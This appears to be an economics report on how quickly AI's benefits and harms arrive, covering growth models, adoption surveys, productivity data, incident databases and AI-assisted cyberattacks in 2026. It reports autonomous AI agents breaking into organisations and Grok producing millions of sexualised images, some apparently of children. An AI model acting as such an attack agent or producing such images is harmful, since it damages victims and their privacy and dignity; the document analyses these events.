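In Jones and Tonetti's model, most growth comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity. They measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, a step they call "heroic". The calculation is sensitive to those judgments. They estimate that machines' productivity at a task has grown at least 3.6 percentage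 points a year faster than people's, but if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The model also shows how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some set of tasks and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would add 18 percent. Jones's published article gives a similar figure, 19 percent, but for half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, which would make the links weaker still.

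These are estimates of one-off gains, and they leave out the extra research and investment that richer firms could afford, as well as anything GDP does not measure. Jones points out that AI might help researchers treat cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's, and more years of healthy life could matter more to people than extra income.

### How fast growth could speed up

To study the longer run, Jones and Tonetti let firms automate research as well. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They call this a flywheel. They run the model twice, once with machines improving as they have across American business since 1950 and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

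| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, if machines can do every task |

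If growth keeps accelerating, the equations produce infinite income. Nobody expects that to happen, because land, energy or something else would run short. Growth in the distant future depends on whether a few tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the slower simulation, these tasks make no visible difference for 75 years, so even good data from the next several decades might not show which future is coming.

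Jones and Tonetti think the truth lies somewhere between the two runs. They warn that their numbers may change, and some already have. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February talk in which full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. By May, Jones was showing a fast scenario in which growth reached 13 percent, up from just under 10.

### Critics who expect faster growth

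Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains little specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, although companies have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it cannot represent AI research that mainly speeds up more AI research. Coey would also add digital workers, which firms could multiply much faster than the human workforce grows, and would let people and machines share a task, so that better machines could speed up the bottleneck tasks. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building them into a model.

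Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model with separate research sectors. A discovery in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere was enough to produce runaway growth (a singularity) within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

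Much of Jones and Tonetti's doubt is about that last condition. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a million automated researchers may not work a million times faster than one, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In the past, a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than this waiting did, so historical growth rates may not show how productive a sudden, large increase in researchers would be.

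Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the weak-link logic but expects people to stop being the weak links. He thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by about 2030 and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy would then limit growth more than labour. He also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. An approximate formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper shows how much depends on this:

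feedback strength ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ current growth rate

Growth explodes when the feedback strength is above 1. If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, output grows by 3 percent a year and σ is 0.3, the strength is about 1 at an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and about 2 at 4 percent. Even at a strength of 2, the explosion takes about 40 years in the simulation. McCluskey's forecast implies a far higher automation rate. His main evidence is that AI has improved quickly on cognitive tests, and he has to assume physical work will follow the same pattern.

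If the critics are right, the benefits will come sooner, but so might some harms, because attackers could use the same capable systems.

### One broken link, in numbers

Jones argues that damage to a single link can do great harm, which the blogger behind Future Economist sees as another reason to spend on safety. The idea is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. They are not estimates, and Jones and Tonetti do not calculate the losses, but the formula is a special case of theirs in which σ is 0.5 and nobody moves between tasks:

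Y = 1 ÷ (sum of each task's share ÷ its productivity)

Every task starts with a productivity of 1, so output Y is also 1. If a task with a 2 percent share becomes infinitely productive, Y rises to 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. If its productivity instead falls tenfold, Y falls to 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.2), a loss of about 15 percent. The gain can't exceed about 2 percent, because at best the task stops using any resources. The loss keeps growing as the task's productivity falls, and a hundredfold fall would cut output by about two thirds.

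The difference depends heavily on σ.

| σ | Gain if the task becomes infinitely productive | Loss if its productivity falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 6.6% |

Anyone who thinks weak links will delay AI's benefits for decades should therefore also expect a sudden break to cause large losses. If tasks can replace one another fairly easily, gains and losses are about the same size. The right σ may also differ between the two columns, because firms have years to reorganise around a gradual improvement but only days to work around a failure. When something breaks, σ may be lower than Jones and Tonetti's long-run value.

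The loss also has to last to matter much. A ten-day outage that cut output by 15 percent would reduce that year's output by about 0.4 percent, whereas the 2 percent gain recurs every year. Two and a half months of the gain would make up for the outage, even if the gain arrived many years later. Outages this severe would have to total about seven weeks every year to cancel the gain altogether. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered the same afternoon. Regulators then introduced new trading curbs, such as circuit breakers.

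By this calculation, a sudden harm outweighs a slow benefit only if it is very large, persistent, repeated or irreversible. An engineered pandemic could be all of these except repeated, and its worst harm would be the deaths, which a formula for output doesn't count.

### Why attackers can skip the slow part

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, appear when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes this point central to their thesis. Harms may not face the same speed limits as benefits, though, because a deployment can be one person with a laptop. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such a person can skip organisational adoption.

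One reason is that an attacker needs only one success. Suppose an AI tool breaks into 1 percent of the systems it tries, and each attempt is independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one break-in is over 99 percent. A hospital could not use a diagnostic tool that worked 1 percent of the time. Unreliability therefore delays many useful products much more than it delays attacks.

Attackers also don't have to be as careful as legitimate users. A bank that wants to use AI for lending has to satisfy its lawyers and regulators, and it is liable if the system treats customers unlawfully. A criminal has already decided to break the law, and the tool's mistakes usually hurt someone else.

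Fitting AI into an existing organisation also slows its benefits. A bank has to connect it to decades-old software, clean up its records and retrain its staff. An attacker doesn't need to make the bank's old systems work well, and may find them easier to break into because they are old.

The reasons to expect quick harm apply best to a first attack. A gang that wants to rob thousands of companies has to recruit people, launder money and negotiate ransoms, and it may have to reorganise to use AI well. A military cyber unit has to follow approval procedures and answer to superiors. Serious crime with AI could therefore begin quickly and still take years to become widespread.

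### What helps defenders

How much harm attackers do also depends on the offence-defence balance. The idea comes from scholars of war, who ask whether attacking or defending is easier and how that affects the chance of conflict. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies it to an AI system's capacity to harm society and to reduce such risks. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes the balance as a question of how far the advances that create new risks of attack also create new ways to defend.

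CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) observes that attackers have long had structural advantages in computer security. A defender has to protect every entrance, while an attacker has to find only one. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders own the systems, so they have deeper access and can test software before anyone else sees it. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails, have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could download fuzzers for free, yet they became standard tools of defence, and much of their funding came from the defenders' side. The adjustment to the internet was still painful. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had a clear advantage for a time, and that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

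The physical steps of a biological attack are weak links that limit the attackers, and AI advice removes only part of the work. If planning and reading made up a third of the effort, then under the same formula, with σ at 0.5, even infinitely good help with them would raise the attackers' output by only half. Kapoor and Narayanan want to make the other steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. Even with these limits, one successful attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Jones's example is a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months.

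Spare capacity and substitutes can also reduce the loss when one task goes badly. In the invented example, a tenfold fall in one task's productivity cut output by 15 percent because nobody could move to that task. If workers and machines could move there freely, output would fall by about 8 percent. But few people can do a specialist's job at short notice, so an organisation has to train substitutes and set up backups before it needs them.

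Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often have neither backups nor security staff, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to be at real risk. Even when someone else finds a software flaw and publishes a fix, a hospital has to find staff to install it, check that it does not disrupt equipment and choose a time to shut systems down. Defence then spreads with the same delay as any other use of AI.

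## How fast are AI's benefits arriving?

Americans have adopted AI faster than their employers have, and employers have adopted it faster than their productivity has risen. People who say AI is spreading quickly and people who say it has barely started may both be right, because the first group is counting users and the second is looking for extra output. It helps to time separately when people get access to AI, when firms use it, and when its effects can be measured.

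### Half the population, under two hours a week

Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that by November 2025 about half of Americans were using generative AI outside work and 41 percent of the workforce were using it on the job. Both shares had grown by about ten percentage points in a year. But only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

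Even regular users spend little time on AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The average executive used AI for about 1.5 hours a week. About 3,000 American employees averaged 1.8 hours, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. Use is growing quickly, though. Among British executives, the average rose by about half in less than a year, and the share who never used AI at work fell from 45 to 25 percent.

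Much of what people get from a free chatbot never appears in GDP, which counts only what they pay. Economists call the value of a product to its users beyond its price consumer surplus. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The total for 2024, only two years after ChatGPT appeared, was about $97 billion, or roughly 0.3 percent of American GDP. The figure is rough because people find it hard to put a price on free things, and it leaves out harm to anyone else. Still, the benefit is sizeable, and it did not depend on any firm reorganising.

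Readers may be gaining in a similar way. Reimers and Waldfogel, whose study Imas summarises, found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but the best thousand new books each month in each category improved. They think the larger market could eventually raise consumer surplus by 25 to 50 percent.

### A quarter of firms or more than half?

Every two weeks the Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 American businesses on whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which also covers a builder who uses a chatbot only to write advertisements. The share saying yes rose from 10 percent in September 2025 to 17.3 percent in November, according to EIG, a think tank. Under the old wording the share had been rising by about a quarter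 of a point a month, so the new question probably explains nearly all of the jump. Joining the two series would therefore exaggerate the growth in AI use.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that, on the new wording, the share rose steadily to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Large firms use AI most. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to that date and found 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49, and 21.1 percent among those with five to nine. The share among the very smallest firms was slightly higher than in this last group, at 23.3 percent, perhaps because many of them are new.

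In October the bureau reworded the question again to comply with an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence". The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Payment records give a much higher figure. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a customer as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. By that measure, 55.9 percent of its customers had adopted AI in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp says in its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) that its customers are keener on technology than typical American firms. That pushes the figure up, but Ramp also misses free tools and, as the St. Louis Fed notes in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), AI features inside other software. Ramp changed its method in June 2026,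 so the 50.4 percent it reported for March is not directly comparable with the September figure.

Surveys of executives give higher figures still, partly because many of these surveys give more weight to large firms. If nine firms have 10 workers each, a tenth has 210, and only the large firm and one small one use AI, then 20 percent of firms use AI but 73 percent of people work for a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers.

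Weighting explains less of the gap than this example suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms in the same Census survey were using AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's survey of American executives, also weighted by employment, gave 78 percent in the same months. So weighting closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. Allen attributes much of the rest to the mix of firms in each sample, but the questions also differ. Executives tick the technologies they use from a list that includes robots and image generators, and they may feel pressure to look modern.

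| What the survey counts | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, each counted once | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American firms, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| American workers who use generative AI on the job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp's customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
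| American firms, according to their executives, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's global survey | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Most firms that use AI use it lightly. TechInformed reports that in Ramp's records, the median adopter spends $12 per employee a month, while the top 1 percent spend $7,401. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters use AI in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing.

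The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports from the same Census data that 64 percent of adopters changed nothing about the business in order to use AI. Fifteen percent trained existing staff, 15 percent built new workflows and just over 1 percent hired anyone with AI skills. Most adopters may therefore not have started the slow work of reorganising. This counts against the J-curve as an explanation for weak productivity, because a firm that has reorganised nothing has made little hidden investment that could pay off later.

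### What executives have noticed so far

In *Firm Data on AI*, 89 percent of executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29 percent over the three years, or about 0.1 percent a year. This average is approximate because executives chose between ranges such as "less than 5 percent", and Yotzov and colleagues counted every small gain as 2.5 percent and every large one as 7.5 percent.

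The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and the Americans among them expect about 2.3 percent. Yet 60 percent expect no effect at their own firm over that period. The American figure is roughly 0.75 percent a year, close to what computers were adding when Solow remarked that he could not see them in the productivity statistics. If the executives are right, AI's benefits will still be hard for many people to see in 2029.

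These executives have a good record of predicting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. The effect of a technology that changes every few months is harder to predict, and their expectations are rising. British executives expected a gain of 1.5 percent in early 2025 and 1.9 percent by the following winter.

Chief financial officers report larger gains. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 of them and, as Imas describes, put the 2025 gain at about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. But the gains the officers perceived were well above the gains measured from their firms' revenues.

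Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Workers had taken up chatbots quickly, but two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2 percent. Workers may still have produced more, but any extra output had not noticeably raised their pay or shortened their hours.

### Has the payoff begun in the United States?

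In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI had begun to raise US productivity. Revised figures had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have been producing more. He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the past decade, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. He wrote that the country was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", though it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this.

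Official figures for 2025 can support either side. Output per hour in the fourth quarter was 2.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But the 2025 average was only 2.2 percent above the 2024 average, after rising 3.0 percent in 2024, as CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* notes. Annual averages therefore show productivity growth slowing in the year when Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from AI began to appear.

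Productivity growth has stayed good since then without speeding up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, then revised the figure to 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures jump around, as Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, and the rise from a year earlier was 2.4 percent. The bureau puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.3 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. That is a clear improvement, but it only brings the country back to its average since 1947 of 2.2 percent.

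Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, doubted in February that any of this came from AI. He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. Slok wrote that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

The timing also makes it very unlikely that AI started the acceleration in U.S. productivity, though AI may be helping to sustain it. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023. In September of that year, only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

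Others have come to share Brynjolfsson's view. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, calculates that productivity is 2.2 percent above the forecast the Congressional Budget Office made just before the pandemic. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics points to the information and communication industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell.

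Growth is 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, and how much of that increase AI could explain depends heavily on which survey one trusts. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* report gains of about 0.1 percent a year, which would explain an eighth of it. The chief financial officers' figures for 2025 would explain between half and all of it.

Comparing industries gives limited evidence of AI's effect on productivity. Over the past year, productivity fell slightly in manufacturing but rose in the economy as a whole. AI may explain some of this gap, since office industries use it most, but manufacturing productivity has barely grown since 2007, so the gap may have other causes.

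Comparing firms is a better test. If AI is responsible, its heavy users should pull ahead of similar firms after they adopt it but not before. Among Ramp's customers, the quarter that spent most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while those that spent nothing increased theirs by 15 percent. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT. But a firm whose sales are rising has more money to spend on software, and revenue can grow without productivity growing. In *Firm Data on AI*, firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI, but either could have caused the other.

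The evidence so far is consistent with AI contributing modestly to a rise in productivity growth that began for other reasons. Brynjolfsson's case would become much stronger if growth rose above its current rate of about 2.3 percent as more firms reorganised around AI. Slok's doubts would look justified if growth stayed near that rate while the share of firms using AI kept climbing.

### Benefits that came at once

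Some gains from AI arrived as soon as people began using it, but economy-wide averages hide them. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with an AI system that helped decide which scans needed a second reader. The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, with no more false alarms. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other.

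The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which show what the radiologists had missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Imas cautions that finding more cancers does not prove that fewer women will die, and that the trial took place in one country with experienced radiologists. But the trial shows how a benefit can begin long before anyone has proved it. The radiologists saved time from the start, while interim results appeared in 2023 and full results came only in 2026, because missed cancers take time to appear.

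Screening was an easy place to start because the clinics already had digital images and a fixed routine, the AI system did one well-defined task, and radiologists still made the decisions. Customer support has some of the same advantages. When a software company gradually gave 5,172 support agents an AI assistant, they resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced agents resolved more than 30 percent more.

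Programming is the clearest case of a fast benefit, although early trials produced conflicting estimates of its size. In three trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with an AI tool completed 26 percent more code changes, but a smaller share of their builds succeeded. In a much smaller trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but believed they had been faster. AI agents have improved greatly since then. By early 2026, Imas cited engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that agents were doing programming that people had done by hand only weeks earlier. These engineers have unusual advantages, since they know the tools well and a computer can check much of what the tools produce.

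How people use AI can matter as much as whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The assistant saved only about two minutes. Engineers who handed it the whole task scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more.

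Other trials had similar results. Among 640 small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser made no difference to average profits, but it helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. Among 758 consultants, those with GPT-4 worked 25 percent faster and produced better work on tasks that suited the model. On a task that did not suit it, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers. In Argentina, AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated adults on a business problem, but most of the gap returned when the researchers took the assistant away. Wider access alone would not have made all of these people better off. They also had to learn when to rely on the tool, which takes longer than getting access to it.

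### Faster than the electric motor

AI has spread much faster than the electric motor did, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Sixteen years after the first factory motors, electricity supplied less than 5 percent of factory power, whereas AI took about three years to reach a similar share of American employees' working hours. The comparison is loose because a running motor usually did useful work, while an hour with a chatbot may produce nothing.

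New firms are adopting AI fastest. Among the small businesses tracked in JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, 10 percent of the 2025 cohort had paid for AI within six months, a share the 2019 cohort took over six years to reach. Much of the gap exists because there was little AI to buy before 2023, but new firms also have no old systems to replace, much like the new factories of the 1920s.

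The effect on productivity is also early by historical standards, though small. The executives' figure of 0.1 percent a year is about ten times what steam added before 1800, but about a seventh of what computers were adding in Solow's day. AI has quickly benefited people who use it for tasks they can finish and check themselves, and organisations, such as the Swedish clinics, that could fit it into an existing routine. Firms that need to redesign their work first have seen little benefit.

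American businesses predicted the short-run spread of AI fairly well. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using it within six months, and six months later just over 21 percent were, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed summarises. Between November 2025 and October 2026 the share grew at a rate of about eight percentage points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by around the end of 2029. By comparison, electric motors took about ten years to go from supplying a quarter of factory power to supplying half.

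## How fast are AI's harms arriving?

Statistical offices have measured productivity for decades, but they have no comparable series for AI's harms. The closest substitutes are databases of news reports, which cover dramatic events much better than gradual ones. Breach reports, court cases, payroll records and a few medical studies fill some of the gaps.

### What a rising count of incidents means

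The AI Incident Database lists events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes a new event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has largely automated this work. Its monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD calls an event an incident if it caused harm and a hazard if it only could have.

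The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the consultancy RockCyber. Recorded incidents rose 56 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025. But the news site Cybernews counted only 346 cases for 2025 in the same database, TechRound (2026) reports. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) mentions that totals for past years change because editors keep adding older cases.

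The number of new entries also depends on what the editors have been working on. They added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). They added 148 from May to July 2026, but Atherton (2026) warns that this batch includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo and others that the editors added while working through older coverage.

Even a perfectly consistent count would mix three things:

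reported incidents = amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The rising count of incidents is compatible with AI becoming safer per use, as steamboats and cars did, because use has also grown quickly. The share of American workers using generative AI on the job rose by about a third in the year to November 2025, and the time British executives spent on AI rose by about half in less than a year. If both patterns held everywhere, total use roughly doubled, and a 55 percent rise in incidents would mean that harm per use fell by about a fifth. If journalists also became keener to report on AI, it fell by more. This calculation is very loose, because time spent using AI at work has little to do with the deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) that make up much of the database.

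The kinds of incident have changed too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the database's entries by cause, and it classes 51 percent as intentional. The share that came from AI systems failing at their task has fallen since 2021, while the share involving fraud and manipulation has grown. Tools that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all incidents. Most of these harms need only one person with a tool, which fits the idea that misuse can cause harm without the reorganisation that delays AI's benefits.

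But the incident databases are a poor test of whether AI's harms are mostly fast, because they record only events that have a date and a news story. A junior job that a firm never advertised has neither, so the count would look much the same whether slow harms were negligible or enormous. The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of coverage, which removes some of the effect of growing press interest but still measures what journalists write about.

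### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks are the best-documented case of a fast harm. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said of AI's effect on hacking: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but by late September attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). As of 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

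Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The increase had been under way for two to three months before the agency reported it publicly. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", software that plans and carries out a break-in after a human operator gives it a goal. Security teams originally used such tools to test their own organisations' defences.

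Agencies worry most about ARTEX, a tool its developers released as open-source software in July 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the FBI traced malicious use of it to August at the latest, within weeks of its release. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the tool kept spreading. By late November a scan had found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and 90 percent of them had first appeared after the removal, though some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

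Before ARTEX, attackers were already using a similar tool, HexStrike, as The Hacker News reported in September 2025. Counting from that report, this harm took about a year to go from first known abuse to a rise that a national agency could see. That is slower than "within weeks" suggests, but much faster than AI has raised national productivity.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, reports that campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors had begun by October. It does not give the number of incidents. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" incidents but does not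 distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

The security company CrowdStrike linked an October campaign to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine. Microsoft described a separate Chinese state-aligned group that, in several attacks, gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent working from very basic instructions found a way in after 90 minutes, according to a CrowdStrike analyst (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

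### Japan's breach reports, and how much AI mattered

Japan has the best monthly figures. Companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The table gives the number of reports involving unauthorised access, from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access*.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
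|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. Over the whole period, leaks exposed about 260 million personal records. That is more than twice Japan's population, so the data of many people must have leaked more than once.

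The figures are preliminary and may count the same event more than once. If a company has outsourced its data handling, both it and its contractor may report the event. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) explains that one break-in at a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers. Part of the October jump may come from a few large attacks. However, the count leaves out many banks and telecoms companies, which report to other ministries.

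Reports were also rising before ARTEX existed. The commission received 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month, and April's figure was already more than 50% above that average. Something other than ARTEX was pushing up the number of reports, possibly other AI tools. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI. Japan's national cyber office found inadequate basic security in several cases and also pointed to attackers' use of AI, according to an ITmedia report on the government's warning to businesses (Umebayashi, 2026).

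These explanations fit together, because AI makes it cheaper to search for old mistakes. The NCSC told organisations that none of the weaknesses attackers used in Britain was new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks were also easy to detect, though that may change if developers make the tools stealthier. AI mostly made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, so attackers can now find weaknesses that did no harm for years because nobody had looked for them.

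### The shrinking time to patch

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also alerts attackers to the flaw, so organisations have to install the fix before attackers learn to use the flaw. Google's security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018–19, 44 days in 2020–21, 32 days in 2021–22 and only five days in 2023. Another firm, VulnCheck, found that 28 percent of the flaws first known to have been exploited in early 2025 were attacked within a day of disclosure.

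AI cannot have caused most of this fall, which came before AI agents could hack competently. The figures may also overstate the speed, because the 2023 average would leave out flaws from that year that attackers began exploiting much later. Even so, AI attackers arrived when defenders already had little time. The NCSC now wants organisations to install urgent fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital that needs a week to test a fix on its equipment can't install it that quickly.

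Hurrying to fix flaws can also cause harm. In November 2026, technology outages disrupted services across the United States, and Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of them. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that destroys a lot but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. If Joyce is right, some of the damage will lead to better security later, but that won't undo the data leaks that happen in the meantime.

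### Fakes, cloned voices and chatbots

Sexualised deepfakes have spread even faster. The technique got its name in late 2017 from a Reddit user who swapped celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, and for several years making them took some skill. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let users of the social network X edit photographs with its chatbot Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the totals are uncertain, but people could not have made images at anything near that rate by hand. X restricted the feature in January, but this did not remove the copies people had already saved.

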